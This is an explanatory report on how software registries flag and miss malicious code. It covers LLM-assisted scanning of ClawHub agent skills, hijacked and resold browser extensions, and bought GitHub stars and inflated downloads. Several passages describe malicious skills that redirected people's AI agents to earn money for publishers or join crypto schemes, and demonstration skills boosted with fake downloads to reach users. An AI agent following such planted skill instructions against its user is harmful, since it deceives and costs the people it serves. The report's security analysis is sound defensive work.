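The final model's verdicts often differ from the scanners' results. Of the 5,225 skills that VirusTotal had flagged, the model judged 1,847 clean and only 150 malicious. It also marked 5,333 skills as suspicious although no scanner had returned a positive result. Fifty of its 206 malicious verdicts (24.3%) also had no positive scan, and Koc and colleagues attribute those to the skills' origin, their metadata and the moderation record.

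A malicious verdict without a positive scan could be sound, for instance if a known malware publisher had returned under a new name. But it is harder to contest, because a developer can show that a suspicious line of code is harmless, but would struggle to rebut a moderation history they may not be able to see in full.

Some skills judged malicious aren't malware. One skill in the study was openly offered as a way to get past the tests that websites use to keep out bots. Koc and colleagues compare it to the "potentially unwanted" programs that antivirus companies list separately from malware, and think a registry may reasonably refuse to distribute it. That seems right, but calling such a skill "malicious" is misleading, because the person who installs it may get exactly what they wanted.

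The model rated its confidence as high in 87.1% of its verdicts, but that is little evidence of how often it was right. Koc and colleagues call the verdicts "silver" labels, meaning automated judgements that are useful for research but have not been checked by people. The collection includes some skills that people had independently confirmed as malicious, but the researchers did not release those labels. The 37.8% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of dangerous skills or the share of false positives.

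The data are also partly circular. SkillSpector relies partly on a language model, and the OpenAI model is given its findings before producing a verdict. SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the suspicious skills, but this may mean that the second model often relied on the first, or that both models have similar biases about what looks risky. Koc and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but reply that it would make the tools agree more, so it can't have produced the disagreement that is their main finding. The reply is fair, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether the verdict on their skill was right.

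### A maintainer's suspicious skill

One of the study's examples is a skill for controlling Roku televisions, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer. The model marked it as suspicious. Koc and colleagues describe the skill as genuine, but it accepted commands through the messaging service Telegram and a local channel on the computer. The author had not properly disclosed either route, and neither had clear controls on who could use it.

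The flag was a false positive if "suspicious" means that the author is probably an attacker, but it was correct if the word means that users should read the details before installing the skill. Knowing the author personally would not have made the Telegram route any safer. Koc and colleagues intend the second meaning. But in ordinary use the word suggests bad intent, so a developer who sees it on their page will probably respond to the accusation rather than fix the defect.

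SkillSpector's categories raise the same problem. It reported possible data exfiltration (sending data out of the user's control) for 2.9% of clean skills and 3.9% of suspicious ones. This finding hardly distinguishes the two groups, because many useful skills send data somewhere, as an email summariser does when it delivers its summary. Dangerous code execution distinguished them much better, with reports for 0.7% of clean skills and 5.2% of suspicious ones.

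*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), from the publishers of a library of research skills, reports that security rules repeatedly flagged skills for reading their own access key and using it to call their own service. The publishers list this as a systematic false positive and ask readers to check a finding against the skill before acting on it. They left a related rule out of their count of false alarms because it had found a genuine fault, which they fixed.

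OpenClaw later changed its labels, which cleared up part of the confusion. By July, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, a skill could be labeled Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, with a separate risk level for how much power it has. A skill that publishes posts might receive Review and a medium risk level without implying that its author meant harm. The developer of the Roku skill could therefore accept that it has considerable power and still dispute a claim of malice.

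### Outside checks on the flags

Independent researchers have found similarly high rates of flagging. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected scan results from ClawHub in March. The registry's own scanner had flagged 41.9% of the skills it had examined, and VirusTotal had flagged 36.2%. In the OpenClaw and NVIDIA study less than three months later, VirusTotal's rate was under 8%. Skills are unlikely to have improved that much. The March figure probably included the Gemini verdicts, while the later one mostly reflects antivirus engines. A developer's chance of a VirusTotal flag could therefore fall by three-quarters or more without any change to the code.

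Holzbauer and colleagues also ran two other tools on ClawHub's skills. A classifier that used OpenAI's GPT-5.3 flagged 38.8%, close to the registry's own rate, while a scanner from Cisco flagged 16.7%. The similar rates from the two language models do not show that the models were right, since related models may make the same mistakes.

The researchers tested whether flagged skills still looked suspicious when considered alongside the GitHub projects they came from. They drew a random sample from skills that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 classifier had flagged as serious risks. A language model then compared each skill with its project's documentation and code. Of 2,887 cases, only 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious.

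That result probably overstates how many of the flags were wrong. The model was given only short extracts from each project, and an attacker could write a harmless-looking project around a harmful skill. The method also counted a case as suspicious only if the project itself looked suspicious. Two researchers checked a sample by hand and judged all 18 of the projects they could still open to be benign. But if one project in ten were malicious, a sample of 18 would still contain no malicious ones about 15% of the time.

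The sample also excluded ClawHub, which hosts skills itself and often has no linked project to examine. So the 0.52% figure can't be applied to ClawHub's suspicious verdicts. But the extra check cost about one US cent per skill, so adding it may be a cheap improvement. OpenClaw already advises publishers to link to their source code when possible, which gives reviewers something to compare with the skill.

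*MalSkills* (2026) measured the precision of a different detector more directly. The detector flagged 620 of 150,108 skills across seven registries, and two researchers confirmed 400 of them as malicious, a precision of about 65%. Many of the 220 mistakes were harmless skills that downloaded and ran an installer or used a password to reach a remote service. Precision was this low even though the detector flagged only about 0.4% of skills, roughly the share that ClawHub calls malicious. Flags on 38% of a registry, read as accusations of malware, could reach 65% precision only if about a quarter of all skills were malware.

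Popularity does not seem to protect a skill from being flagged. Rotifer, which makes a competing scanner, found that about a third of ClawHub's 50 most downloaded skills carried a suspicious label, close to the rate for the whole registry. On Skills.sh, another registry, Holzbauer and colleagues found that at least one scanner had flagged 16% of skills with more than 1,000 installs, compared with 19% of all skills. This is probably because the scanners respond to abilities that popular and obscure skills share, since they often flag ordinary network access and installation steps, although popular skills may instead be nearly as risky as the rest.

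### A developer who took the code out

When scanning began in February, developers whose skills were wrongly flagged could appeal only by emailing OpenClaw's security address. OpenClaw promised to review these cases but set no deadline. Some developers instead complained publicly on ClawHub's GitHub page, much as Astorino had done with Microsoft.

One of them, iret77, had written Clawsy, a Mac app that gives OpenClaw access to screenshots, the clipboard, the camera and a shared folder. ClawHub had marked the accompanying skill as suspicious. In *False positive*, issue 781 on that page, iret77 blamed an install script in earlier versions. The script copied files into OpenClaw's extensions folder, changed its settings and restarted one of its components. The developer called these steps legitimate but conceded that scanners had "understandably" flagged them.

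The developer then removed all the code from the skill and asked for a rescan. Version 0.9.34 contained two text documents and a list of requirements. In a second issue, number 782, iret77 said that version 0.9.35 had only the two documents.

The instructions in version 0.9.34 told the user to download the install script from GitHub and run it immediately, so the same kind of code would still reach the user's computer. ClawHub could no longer scan that code as part of the skill, and the developer could change it at any time after the scan. The change therefore made the skill look safer to a scanner, even though it was now harder for anyone to check. Nothing suggests that iret77 meant to deceive anyone, since the issue explains exactly where the script went.

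It may not even have helped with the scanner. Downloading a script and running it at once is one of the patterns that caused false positives in *MalSkills*, and attackers had used the same pattern in the campaigns of early 2026. ClawHub would have had good reason to keep its warning, at least if "suspicious" means that a user should look before installing. By mid-March, OpenClaw had not assigned anyone to issue 781.

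A reviewer could have resolved the case better by asking the developer to keep the script in the package and explain each step. ClawHub could then have examined the exact version that users would run. Registries that tell developers to fix and resubmit need to consider what the easiest fix is, which for Clawsy was to move the script out of the package.

### From an email address to automatic penalties

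By May, OpenClaw had added rescans on request, and in some cases an owner could appeal from the skill's page by explaining what had changed or why the flag was wrong. OpenClaw also let publishers attach a note for ClawScan when they uploaded a skill. Clawsy's developer could have used this note to explain why an installer needed to change OpenClaw's settings.

The note lets developers answer before the verdict, which neither Microsoft nor Google offers in the procedures described so far. An attacker can write a plausible explanation too, so ClawScan has to compare the note with what the skill does. OpenClaw said that it treated expected behaviour, such as using a declared password for a named service, differently from hidden forwarding of the same password.

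Under the May rules, ClawHub also automatically placed a hold on any publisher whose uploaded skill was flagged as malicious by static analysis. The hold hid all the publisher's skills, including those with no flag, and any new ones started out hidden. An administrator could lift it. A security tool may well contain the patterns it searches for, and OpenClaw seems to have expected scans to flag such tools by mistake. Its example of the command for lifting a hold gives the reason as "False positive from security tool scanning".

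An account-wide hold makes sense against a publisher like the one behind the 314 skills that VirusTotal analysed. But if an honest developer had 20 skills, a single mistaken match would have hidden all 20 before a person looked at any of them. By July, OpenClaw described static findings as background for ClawScan that could not block an installation on their own. Its later rules still allow holds on publishers, but they refer more generally to "severe findings or policy issues".

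By June, developers who had lost their ClawHub accounts could appeal through a form, according to ClawHub's *Safety and Operations*. Astorino had no such route after Microsoft banned him. If ClawHub blocked a skill as malicious, its developer could also download the stored scan results for that version. These results and the written findings give the developer much better material for a reply than Microsoft's mention of "multiple red flags".

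Developers can also test a skill before they upload it, because ClawScan is available as a program that runs SkillSpector and Cisco's scanner on a local folder. This helps honest developers find undeclared permissions, but it also lets attackers check whether a malicious skill will pass. Google withholds details about malware decisions to avoid giving attackers this kind of help. OpenClaw has accepted more of that risk so that publishers can see how its checks work.

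The rules in force in late November 2026 rely more on automation. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub checks publishers daily for signs of abuse. A publisher who reaches the threshold for a possible ban can receive an automatic warning with a deadline. If the publisher still meets the threshold at the next scan after the deadline, ClawHub may act against the account automatically. ClawHub does not use less certain signals in this process.

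A warning is an improvement on Astorino's experience. But the rules don't define the signals, give the threshold or state how long a publisher has to respond. They also don't guarantee that a person will review the case before the penalty takes effect. A developer who has done nothing wrong may not know what to change, and can use the appeal form only after losing the account.

Under the same rules, a developer with a blocked skill should read the scan results, fix the listing and upload a new version. That is sensible if the scanner was right, but after a false positive there may be nothing to fix. OpenClaw says it can lift a hold once somebody has confirmed a false positive, but it doesn't explain who confirms it or what evidence they need. It also doesn't give the number of appeals or lifted holds, so outsiders can't use reversals to work out even a minimum number of mistakes.

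### Malicious skills that passed

ClawHub has also let malware through, so weakening the scanners to reduce all these flags would be unsafe. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the registry between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two delivered programs that steal information from Macs, one hid malware from the scanners, and two used people's agents to make money for the publisher. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

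Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such skills, so it has an interest in showing that the registry's own checks are inadequate. Unit 42's five examples also don't show how common such skills are, since it was looking for threats and did not draw a random sample. But *MalSkills* also suggests that registry checks miss malicious skills. It reports 262 previously undisclosed ones on ClawHub and two other registries that already had security checks.

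The two skills that stole information from Macs used a delivery method that security researchers had described in February, yet one of them had a Pass from ClawHub until mid-May. At the end of May, more than 25,000 other skills had a suspicious verdict. The scanners had also warned users about a maintainer's television remote skill.

The two money-making skills show why OpenClaw wants a model to assess purpose as well as code. One was presented as a financial adviser but steered people towards links that paid its publisher. The other drew agents into a scheme to profit from cryptocurrency token launches. Antivirus software has little to detect in either. A reviewer has to work out who benefits from the instructions, and a model that does this for every skill will sometimes flag an honest developer whose explanation is incomplete.

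## Browser extensions that were popular and turned malicious

Most of the malicious skills that researchers found on ClawHub were harmful when first uploaded, whereas browser extensions often become harmful later. An extension may work properly for years, earn good reviews and a store badge, and then turn harmful in a single update. This can happen because the developer sells it, an attacker gains the ability to publish under the developer's name, or the owner decides to add harmful code.

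### How an update inherits trust

Chrome and Edge update extensions automatically by default. A person who installs an extension grants it permissions, such as access to every page they visit, and later versions keep those permissions. If the old version could already read every page, a new version can start copying those pages to a server without a new permission prompt.

The listing also keeps its badges and ratings, although people rated earlier code. Google says the Chrome Web Store ranks extensions partly by their number of ratings and average rating, so a well-rated extension can keep attracting users after it changes. Google also says it does not verify whether reviews are authentic.

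Google reviews updates to extensions as well as new submissions, and it approved the malicious updates to the Cyberhaven and Trust Wallet extensions described below. Koi, which sells software that monitors extensions, is therefore only partly right to argue that stores review an extension at submission and then stop watching. It is unclear whether reviewers are more lenient towards an extension with a good record. *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (2025) used purpose-built harmful extensions to compare the reviews at Chrome's and Firefox's stores, but these were new uploads with no record, so it could not test for such leniency.

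### Extensions that changed hands

By 2017, when *Botnet in the Browser* appeared, attackers were already buying popular extensions and adding malicious code to them. According to Make Tech Easier, developers can easily sell extensions on auction sites such as Flippa and transfer them by filling in a Google form. The buyer keeps the permissions that users granted to the seller, and the only sign of the sale is a change in the developer's details.

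QuickLens, a tool for searching images with Google Lens, turned malicious soon after it was sold. According to HEAL Security (2026), its developer published it on 9 October 2025 and listed it for sale two days later. It gained about 7,000 users and a Featured badge, which Google gives to extensions that its staff have reviewed and consider well made. Ownership passed to the buyer on 1 February 2026, less than four months after the extension was published. The malicious update followed on 17 February, according to SC Media's *Chrome extension ‘QuickLens’ removed after stealing crypto and spreading malware* (2026), and Google later removed the extension.

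The same developer had launched ShotBird, a screenshot tool with 800 users. *From a Sophisticated Browser-Extension Supply-Chain Compromise to a VibeCoded Twist* (monxresearch-sec, 2026) reports that after an apparent transfer, this extension, which was also Featured, began showing fake update prompts and capturing what people typed into forms. When The Hacker News (2026) reported on both extensions in March, QuickLens was gone from the store but ShotBird was still there.

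The security company LayerX found the same pattern in a group of extensions, where malicious code appeared immediately after they changed owners. A sale is therefore a good reason to review an extension again, but not to penalize it, since many buyers presumably want to run it honestly.

Some new owners are harder to catch. "Save Image as Type" had more than a million installs when Google removed it in March 2026, according to Particle.news' *Google Pulls Popular Chrome Extension Over Stealth Affiliate-Fraud Scheme* (2026). It had turned malicious in late 2024, after a quiet change of ownership, and was diverting commissions from shopping sites. The malicious code activated only after a user had saved about ten images, so a reviewer who tried the extension briefly would have seen nothing wrong.

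### The Cyberhaven hijack

Cyberhaven sells software, including a Chrome extension, that stops employees from moving confidential data to insecure places. On 24 December 2024, an attacker sent a phishing email to the extension's public support address. A link in the email led to a genuine Google page, where an employee authorised an app called "Privacy Policy Extension" (Cyberhaven, 2024). This gave the app permission to publish to the Chrome Web Store, so the attacker didn't need the employee's password, and the extra login protection on the account didn't prevent the attack.

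The attacker copied the clean extension, added malicious code and uploaded the result as version 24.10.4. It passed Google's review. The code looked for people who were logged in to Facebook and sent their cookies, access tokens and advertising account details to the attacker.

*Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* (Ting, 2024) reports that malicious code in the extension became active at 01:32 UTC on 25 December. Cyberhaven's own security team detected it at 23:54, about 22 hours later, and removed the package within an hour, but the code remained active until 02:50 on 26 December. Cyberhaven then published a clean version, which browsers installed automatically, as they had the malicious one.

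SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024) reported on several hijacked extensions, including Cyberhaven's. By 2 January 2025, a notice on ADGM's website listed at least 36 extensions, whose users, about 2.6 million in total, might have been at risk. In Cyberhaven's case, only browsers that updated while the malicious version was available received it. Ratings and badges would not have helped those users, because the publisher and the listing had not changed.

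A similar attack hit Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet, exactly a year later. The attacker used a leaked publishing key to release a malicious update and stole about $8.5 million, according to The Hacker News (2025). Bright Defense's *Trust Wallet Chrome Extension Breach Linked to $7 Million Crypto Theft* reports that Trust Wallet's chief executive said this version had also passed review.

Koi recommends that organisations wait 48 to 72 hours before installing extension updates, since somebody flagged the malicious Trust Wallet update within 24 hours. That wait would also have protected Cyberhaven's customers. VS Code's two-hour delay would have been too short in both cases. But a delay works only if somebody else runs or inspects the new version first, and it also delays urgent fixes.

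### ShadyPanda's long wait

No practical delay would have helped against ShadyPanda, Koi's name for a group behind several campaigns on Chrome and Edge. Five of the group's extensions had about 300,000 users in total. One, Clean Master, had more than 200,000 installs and both Featured and Verified badges. Three of the five had been available since 2018 or 2019 and, by Koi's account, all of them worked legitimately until mid-2024.

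An update then gave all five the same malicious code. Every hour, the code contacted a server, downloaded whatever program it found there and ran it in the browser. It also sent the group a record of every website the user visited. If a researcher opened the browser's developer tools to inspect it, the code switched to harmless behaviour. More than a year passed before the stores removed the extensions, and Koi warned that installed copies remained dangerous.

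Koi describes a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. Shared servers and similar code connect the campaigns to one group, but they don't show what the owners of Clean Master intended in 2018. The earliest abuse Koi describes dates from 2023. The owners may have planned the attack from the beginning or turned to it later. Users could not have known which, because the extension would have had the same clean record either way.

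Koi's site had also carried the mistaken accusation against Material Theme, so an accusation published there should not be enough on its own to settle a case. This time, however, the site described specific harmful behaviour and listed the servers that received the data.

Most of the headline figure of 4.3 million infected users comes from installs of five other Edge extensions from the same publisher, including WeTab, which had 3 million. Koi reports that WeTab sent people's browsing history, searches and mouse clicks to servers in China, but describes only two of the five as comprehensive spyware. All five were still available when Koi published its findings. Microsoft then said it had removed them, according to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025).

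### Urban VPN and the AI chats

Urban VPN Proxy, a free tool for private browsing, had more than 6 million Chrome users, a Featured badge and a rating of 4.7 stars from 58,000 reviews. Koi found it while scanning for extensions that could read people's conversations with AI chatbots. The researchers had expected obscure extensions with few installs.

Version 5.5.0 of Urban VPN Proxy, released on 9 July 2025, began copying what people typed into ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots, along with the answers. It did this whether or not the VPN was connected, and users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension. The security firm Koi found the same code in the publisher's other extensions. Together, the extensions had just over 8 million users across eight Chrome and Edge listings, seven of which had Featured badges. When Koi reported this in December 2025, Urban VPN Proxy was still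 in the Chrome store with its badge.

Unlike the other owners, Urban VPN had disclosed some of what it was doing. It stated in its privacy policy that it collected AI prompts and shared them for marketing analytics. It also mentioned AI chats on a consent screen for new users, but presented the collection as protection. People who had installed the extension before July never saw that screen. In the store listing, the developer declared that it did not sell data to third parties outside approved uses.

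Google's rules forbid developers to transfer user data to data brokers, even if a privacy policy discloses the transfer, and Urban VPN is affiliated with a data broker, BiScience. But an appeal over such an extension would depend on whether the rules permit a known practice, whereas Cyberhaven's attacker would have had no defence. *Chrome Web Store policy updates* (Walton, 2026) says the policy changes Google announced in July 2026 will give clearer guidance on how developers must disclose data collection.

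Koi argues that Google's reviewers either failed to examine the collection code or saw no problem with it. Google may instead have awarded the badge before July 2025, in which case the reviewers had approved code that most users no longer had. It is unclear what Google did after the report. In March 2026, a participant in a forum thread titled *Security Report* wrote that Google had apparently removed the extension, restored it and made it the first result for "VPN". The participant linked to a Reddit post, but the claim remains unconfirmed.

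### What installs and ratings predicted

We can't tell from striking cases like these whether popular extensions are usually safer than obscure ones. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) is a more systematic study. It uses data from July 2020 to May 2023, collected through ChromeStats, a service that copies the store's listings every day. Hsu, Tran and Fass identified 10,426 extensions that Google had removed for malware, 15,404 that it had removed for policy violations, and 184 that earlier research had found vulnerable to attack. They compared these with 226,762 extensions that had no known problem.

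Extensions in the three problem groups had a total of 346 million users, including 280 million for malware, though anyone with several of these extensions is counted more than once. The malware had stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after its last update. The researchers call this a minimum, because the harmful code could have been present before that update. But the figure may overstate how long some extensions were actively harmful. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2016) found that extensions can start spying on a remote command or at a set time, without an update.

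| | Removed for malware | No known problem |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of users | 27,000 | 11,000 |
| User count that a quarter of extensions exceeded | 5,000 | 220 |
| Share with no ratings | 52% | 32% |
| Median rating, where there was one | 4.997 | 5 |

In these data, having many users did not indicate that an extension was safe. This does not show that popularity makes an extension dangerous, since attackers want users and so buy or build extensions that attract them. Google may also examine popular extensions more closely, so malicious extensions with few users could go undetected and be counted in the "no known problem" group.

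The ratings were even less useful for spotting malware, since half of the rated malware scored 4.997 stars or more. An extension with no ratings was somewhat more likely to be malware, but nearly a third of the other extensions had none either. Hsu and colleagues conclude that users may not realise when an extension is dangerous. They doubt that fake reviews explain much of the result, since so many malicious extensions had no reviews.

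A developer's other work was more informative. Developers with at least one extension removed for malware had published almost five such extensions on average, while other developers averaged fewer than one. A clean history therefore has some value, but it is no guarantee. Some of the 218 spying extensions that the 2016 study examined came from developers among the store's 100 most prolific.

*Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) found that scanners from outside the store flagged only 1% of the extensions that Google had labelled as malware. Ninety of the extensions they did not flag had at least 100,000 installs when Google removed them. Some of this disagreement may arise because Google defines malware more broadly.

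Malicious extensions continue to attract large audiences. *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic* (Ofonagoro, October 2026) reported that the extensions had 13.4 million installs, an average of about 42,000 each. Attackers also use smaller extensions, such as the 19 described in TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (September 2026), which averaged about 4,200 users each.

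### Which faults users notice

A large following can still help expose a fault that users can see. If one user in 100,000 would notice a fault and report it, an extension with 800 users would probably receive no reports, while one with 6 million would probably receive about 60. Trust Wallet's users noticed quickly because their money disappeared, and they said so on social media. ShadyPanda's early extensions openly took over people's searches, and the stores removed them within weeks or months. The group's later extensions, which worked out of sight, lasted much longer.

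ModHeader, a tool that web developers use to change the requests their browser sends, had both visible and hidden faults. Stripe OLT (2026), a security company, examined it in July 2026 while responding to an incident. The extension had 900,000 Chrome users but a rating of only 2.9 stars. SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026) reports that it showed adverts and opened advertising tabs, which may explain the poor rating. It also contained hidden code for collecting the names of the websites people visited, which was switched off by default. ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension After Hidden Code Found Collecting Browsing* (2026) says there was no evidence that the extension had sent any of this data. Users could hardly have complained about code that had not yet run. Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader from their stores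 after Stripe OLT found the hidden code.

An extension that copies data in the background usually shows no visible sign of it, even while the code is running. Urban VPN's users still had a working VPN, and shoppers pay the same price when the commission on their purchase goes to the wrong company. If ordinary users can't detect a fault, 6 million of them will produce no more reports than 800. Somebody has to inspect the code or the network traffic to find it, and popularity helps only if it makes researchers more likely to look. Security specialists found the problem in the Cyberhaven, Urban VPN and ModHeader cases.

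Long survival in the store is weak evidence for the same reason. Hsu and colleagues found that about 95% of extensions added in 2021 with at least a million users were still there a year later, compared with about 60% of all extensions added that year. But only 59 extensions had that many users, and Clean Master would have passed the same one-year test several times.

### What a record can prove in an appeal

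When Google removed My Location Guard in 2026, its developer pointed to more than 30,000 users, a Featured badge and over 130 positive reviews. The removal may have been a mistake, but QuickLens and ShotBird, which turned malicious, had the same badge. A stronger appeal would list what had changed in the flagged version since the last one Google accepted, and explain why. The developer could also confirm that the same people still controlled the account. A store that keeps old versions can check the list of changes itself.

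Past use is better evidence of safety when the flagged code is old. If a scanner's new rule flags a function that has run unchanged on millions of machines for five years, the lack of complaints makes it unlikely that the function destroys files or empties bank accounts, but it is weak evidence that the function doesn't quietly collect data.

A hijacked extension requires a different remedy, because the flag is correct even though the developer is innocent. Cyberhaven would have had no grounds to call a flag on version 24.10.4 a false positive. But if Google had permanently banned the company for publishing malware, Cyberhaven could not have sent its customers the repaired version through the store. Google could instead remove the malicious version and hold further updates until the developer regains control.

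After an extension is sold, a reviewer should give little weight to user reviews and badges from before the sale. On the day the malicious QuickLens update went out, the extension's buyer could truthfully have cited satisfied users and Google's endorsement.

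## Fake stars and inflated downloads: how popularity is bought and whether it works

QuickLens and Clean Master attracted users with working products before they turned malicious. Software can also look popular when nobody has used it, because merchants sell stars and anyone can generate downloads with a short script.

On GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code, users give a project a star to bookmark it or show appreciation. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways of getting stars from people who have neither reason to give one. Merchants sell stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100, some users trade them with each other, and some advertising campaigns offer gifts for them. GitHub forbids all three. The buyers include startups that want to impress investors, developers who want a stronger CV and criminals who spread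 malware.

Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?*, cite a price of 0.08 euros for a basic fake GitHub star and 0.80 euros for a "quality" one, so a thousand would cost between 80 and 800 euros. The basic stars tend to vanish within a month, when GitHub removes the accounts behind them, while the quality stars come from accounts that are harder to recognise as bots.

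### How researchers detect fake stars

A paid GitHub star looks the same as one from someone who liked the project. Hao He and colleagues therefore looked for patterns that sellers of fake stars have trouble avoiding. Sellers must either open throwaway accounts or reuse old ones, and they must deliver each order by the promised date. The study, released in 2024 and published in updated form in 2026, uses a tool called StarScout to search a public archive of GitHub activity that contains 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024.

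StarScout first flags accounts that have starred only one repository (GitHub's name for a project and its files) and done at most one other thing, in the same repository on the same day. A real newcomer who lost interest would leave the same record, so the tool ignores these stars unless a repository has at least 50 of them, a common minimum order for bought stars.

StarScout then looks for groups of accounts that act in step. Under the thresholds He and colleagues chose, a group has at least 50 accounts, and at least ten repositories must each have received stars from at least half of those accounts within some 30-day period. To find such groups, StarScout uses an algorithm that Facebook had deployed against fake likes. The algorithm starts from one repository and repeatedly adjusts the period and the group to find the largest match, so it may miss some groups.

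Neither test shows that a repository's owner bought stars. Fake accounts also star well-known projects, apparently to look normal. The researchers therefore attributed a campaign to a repository only if fake stars made up more than a tenth of its total and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and exceeded the real ones.

The two tests flagged 6.0 million stars, just under 2% of those in the archive. After the final step, 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts remained. Campaigns became much more common in 2024, and in July almost 17% of the repositories that received at least 50 stars had one.

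### What the stars promoted

About 90% of the repositories with campaigns had disappeared from GitHub when He and colleagues checked. The archive does not store a repository's files, so the researchers had little more than the names to examine. Many had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and some repositories with similar names that were still online contained malware. The researchers infer that most of the missing ones were disguised malware. About 84% of repositories with campaigns were active for less than ten days, which fits this explanation.

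The researchers also classified a random sample of 299 repositories that were still online and had not appeared on GitHub's trending page or in a package registry. Of these, 31% were spam or phishing, 20% were tutorials or demonstrations, and 15% involved AI. Some of the AI projects were products from startups or code for academic papers, so buying stars isn't proof of malware.

Few campaigns reached the places where professional developers look for software. Only 78 of the repositories appeared in an archive of GitHub's trending lists, although the archive covers just five programming languages. Packages in registries such as PyPI and npm linked to another 229, but about 70% of those packages had no other packages depending on them.

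### How reliable the detection is

He and colleagues tested StarScout on a malware operation that other researchers had already exposed. It found 81% of the operation's 847 repositories and 76% of its 15,672 accounts. They could not measure precision because nobody has a list of which stars are fake, so they compared deletion rates. About 90% of the repositories with campaigns were no longer on GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%.

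Differences this large are hard to explain unless StarScout detected something real. But GitHub also deletes repositories for malware and copyright violations, so a repository's deletion doesn't confirm that its stars were fake.

StarScout can wrongly flag developers, just as a malware scanner can. He and colleagues note that even if it were 99% precise, it would be wrong about roughly 180 repositories. They say its evidence is not enough to justify taking a repository down, and that GitHub would need private information such as IP addresses. Real enthusiasm can also look suspicious. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), a study of open-source frameworks for AI agents, flags stars that meet at least two of three conditions: a new account, an empty profile, and a burst of 50 or more stars in an hour. One burst, for the agent AutoGPT, coincided with the popularity of a demo.

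If GitHub penalised every project that received fake stars, someone could buy them to get a competitor penalised. At the cheapest price, the 51 stars needed to make a small project's month look suspicious would cost about four euros. It would be better to use the flag to decide which repositories to scan for malware first, as He and colleagues suggest. Socket, a security company that worked with them, already warns customers whose software depends on a repository with a history of fake stars, so that they can review it.

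### Whether bought popularity attracts real users

He and colleagues estimated that fake stars boosted a repository's real stars for less than two months. In their model, 1% more fake stars in one month was associated with 0.07% more real stars in the next month and 0.03% more in the month after. The relationship then turned negative, and a 1% larger stock of old fake stars was associated with about 0.04% fewer new real stars. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with 0.36% more in the next month, about five times the increase for fake stars, and that relationship stayed positive.

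The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation. An inexperienced developer, for example, might both buy stars and run a project that few people like. The result is also weak evidence about malware, because the model uses star counts from three months earlier and a repository that lasted ten days can't contribute much to it. Getting fewer stars in the third month wouldn't matter to an attacker who needs victims for only a week.

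In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) avoided the problem of correlation by assigning fake popularity at random. For their first experiment, they randomly picked 100 of the 622 Python packages they found that had appeared on PyPI in the last week of April 2023 and had a public GitHub repository. They asked people they knew to star all 100, and bought 50 more stars for each of 25 of these packages. The median gain was 69 stars for packages with bought stars and 20 for the rest. Most of the packages had started with no stars.

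The researchers then tracked downloads until October, excluding those by known bots. Median downloads did not differ significantly between the groups on any of the five dates they compared. The stars also produced no detectable increase in bug reports, proposed changes or other GitHub activity. Most of the bought stars had disappeared when the researchers checked again, presumably because GitHub had removed them.

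In the second experiment, the researchers inflated downloads with a script that downloaded each of 4,823 randomly chosen packages 100 times, raising the median count from about 20 to about 100. They left another 19,142 packages alone. After the script stopped, the gap between the two groups stayed between 72 and 75 downloads for four months. It should have kept growing if a higher count attracted people.

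### What the experiments could not detect

These results are good evidence that a little fake popularity does not help a typical new package. In the second experiment, the researchers could rule out a lasting gain of more than about 0.1 downloads a day at the median. The mean was far less certain because a few very popular packages dominate it, and the data were compatible with an average gain of up to 4,211 downloads a day. The experiment would probably have missed an effect that helped a handful of packages enormously and the rest not at all.

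An attacker may need only a few successes. Shen and colleagues point out that even one organisation adopting a malicious package could be serious, and that their experiments had too little statistical power to detect such a small effect. Only 25 packages received the larger number of stars.

The researchers also kept the changes small and made them only once, because they were manipulating other people's projects without permission. A commercial campaign could keep adding stars for months. It is unclear how many developers saw the inflated download counts, since PyPI publishes its download logs as a separate public database.

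Popularity had a clearer effect in an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, where showing download counts in an artificial music market made the higher-ranked songs even more successful. Shen and colleagues, who contrast their own results with this experiment, suggest that developers are harder to influence because a bad package can break their software, and because they can check its documentation and how actively it is maintained. That explanation is plausible for a programmer choosing a library, but less so for someone who wants an assistant to sort their email.

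Another difference, which may matter more, is that Shen and colleagues kept the number of stars low enough that the packages would not reach GitHub's trending page. They were testing whether a higher number persuades people who have already found a package, not what happens when fake popularity moves software to the top of a list.

### The two ClawHub demonstrations

ClawHub ranked skills partly by downloads, so a higher count made a skill easier to find. In late January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of the security company Dvuln, published a skill called "What Would Elon Do" and added about 4,000 fake downloads. According to The Stack, it reached the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries installed it before O'Reilly ended the experiment. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that the skill only displayed a message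 telling users they had been "harmlessly" hacked.

Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a larger demonstration. The security company published a skill that managed Outlook email and calendars but also sent the user's name and network domain to Silverfort. Its researchers then added more than 20,000 fake downloads, which put the skill first in its category. Over the next six days, they recorded about 3,900 runs in more than 50 cities, including some at public companies.

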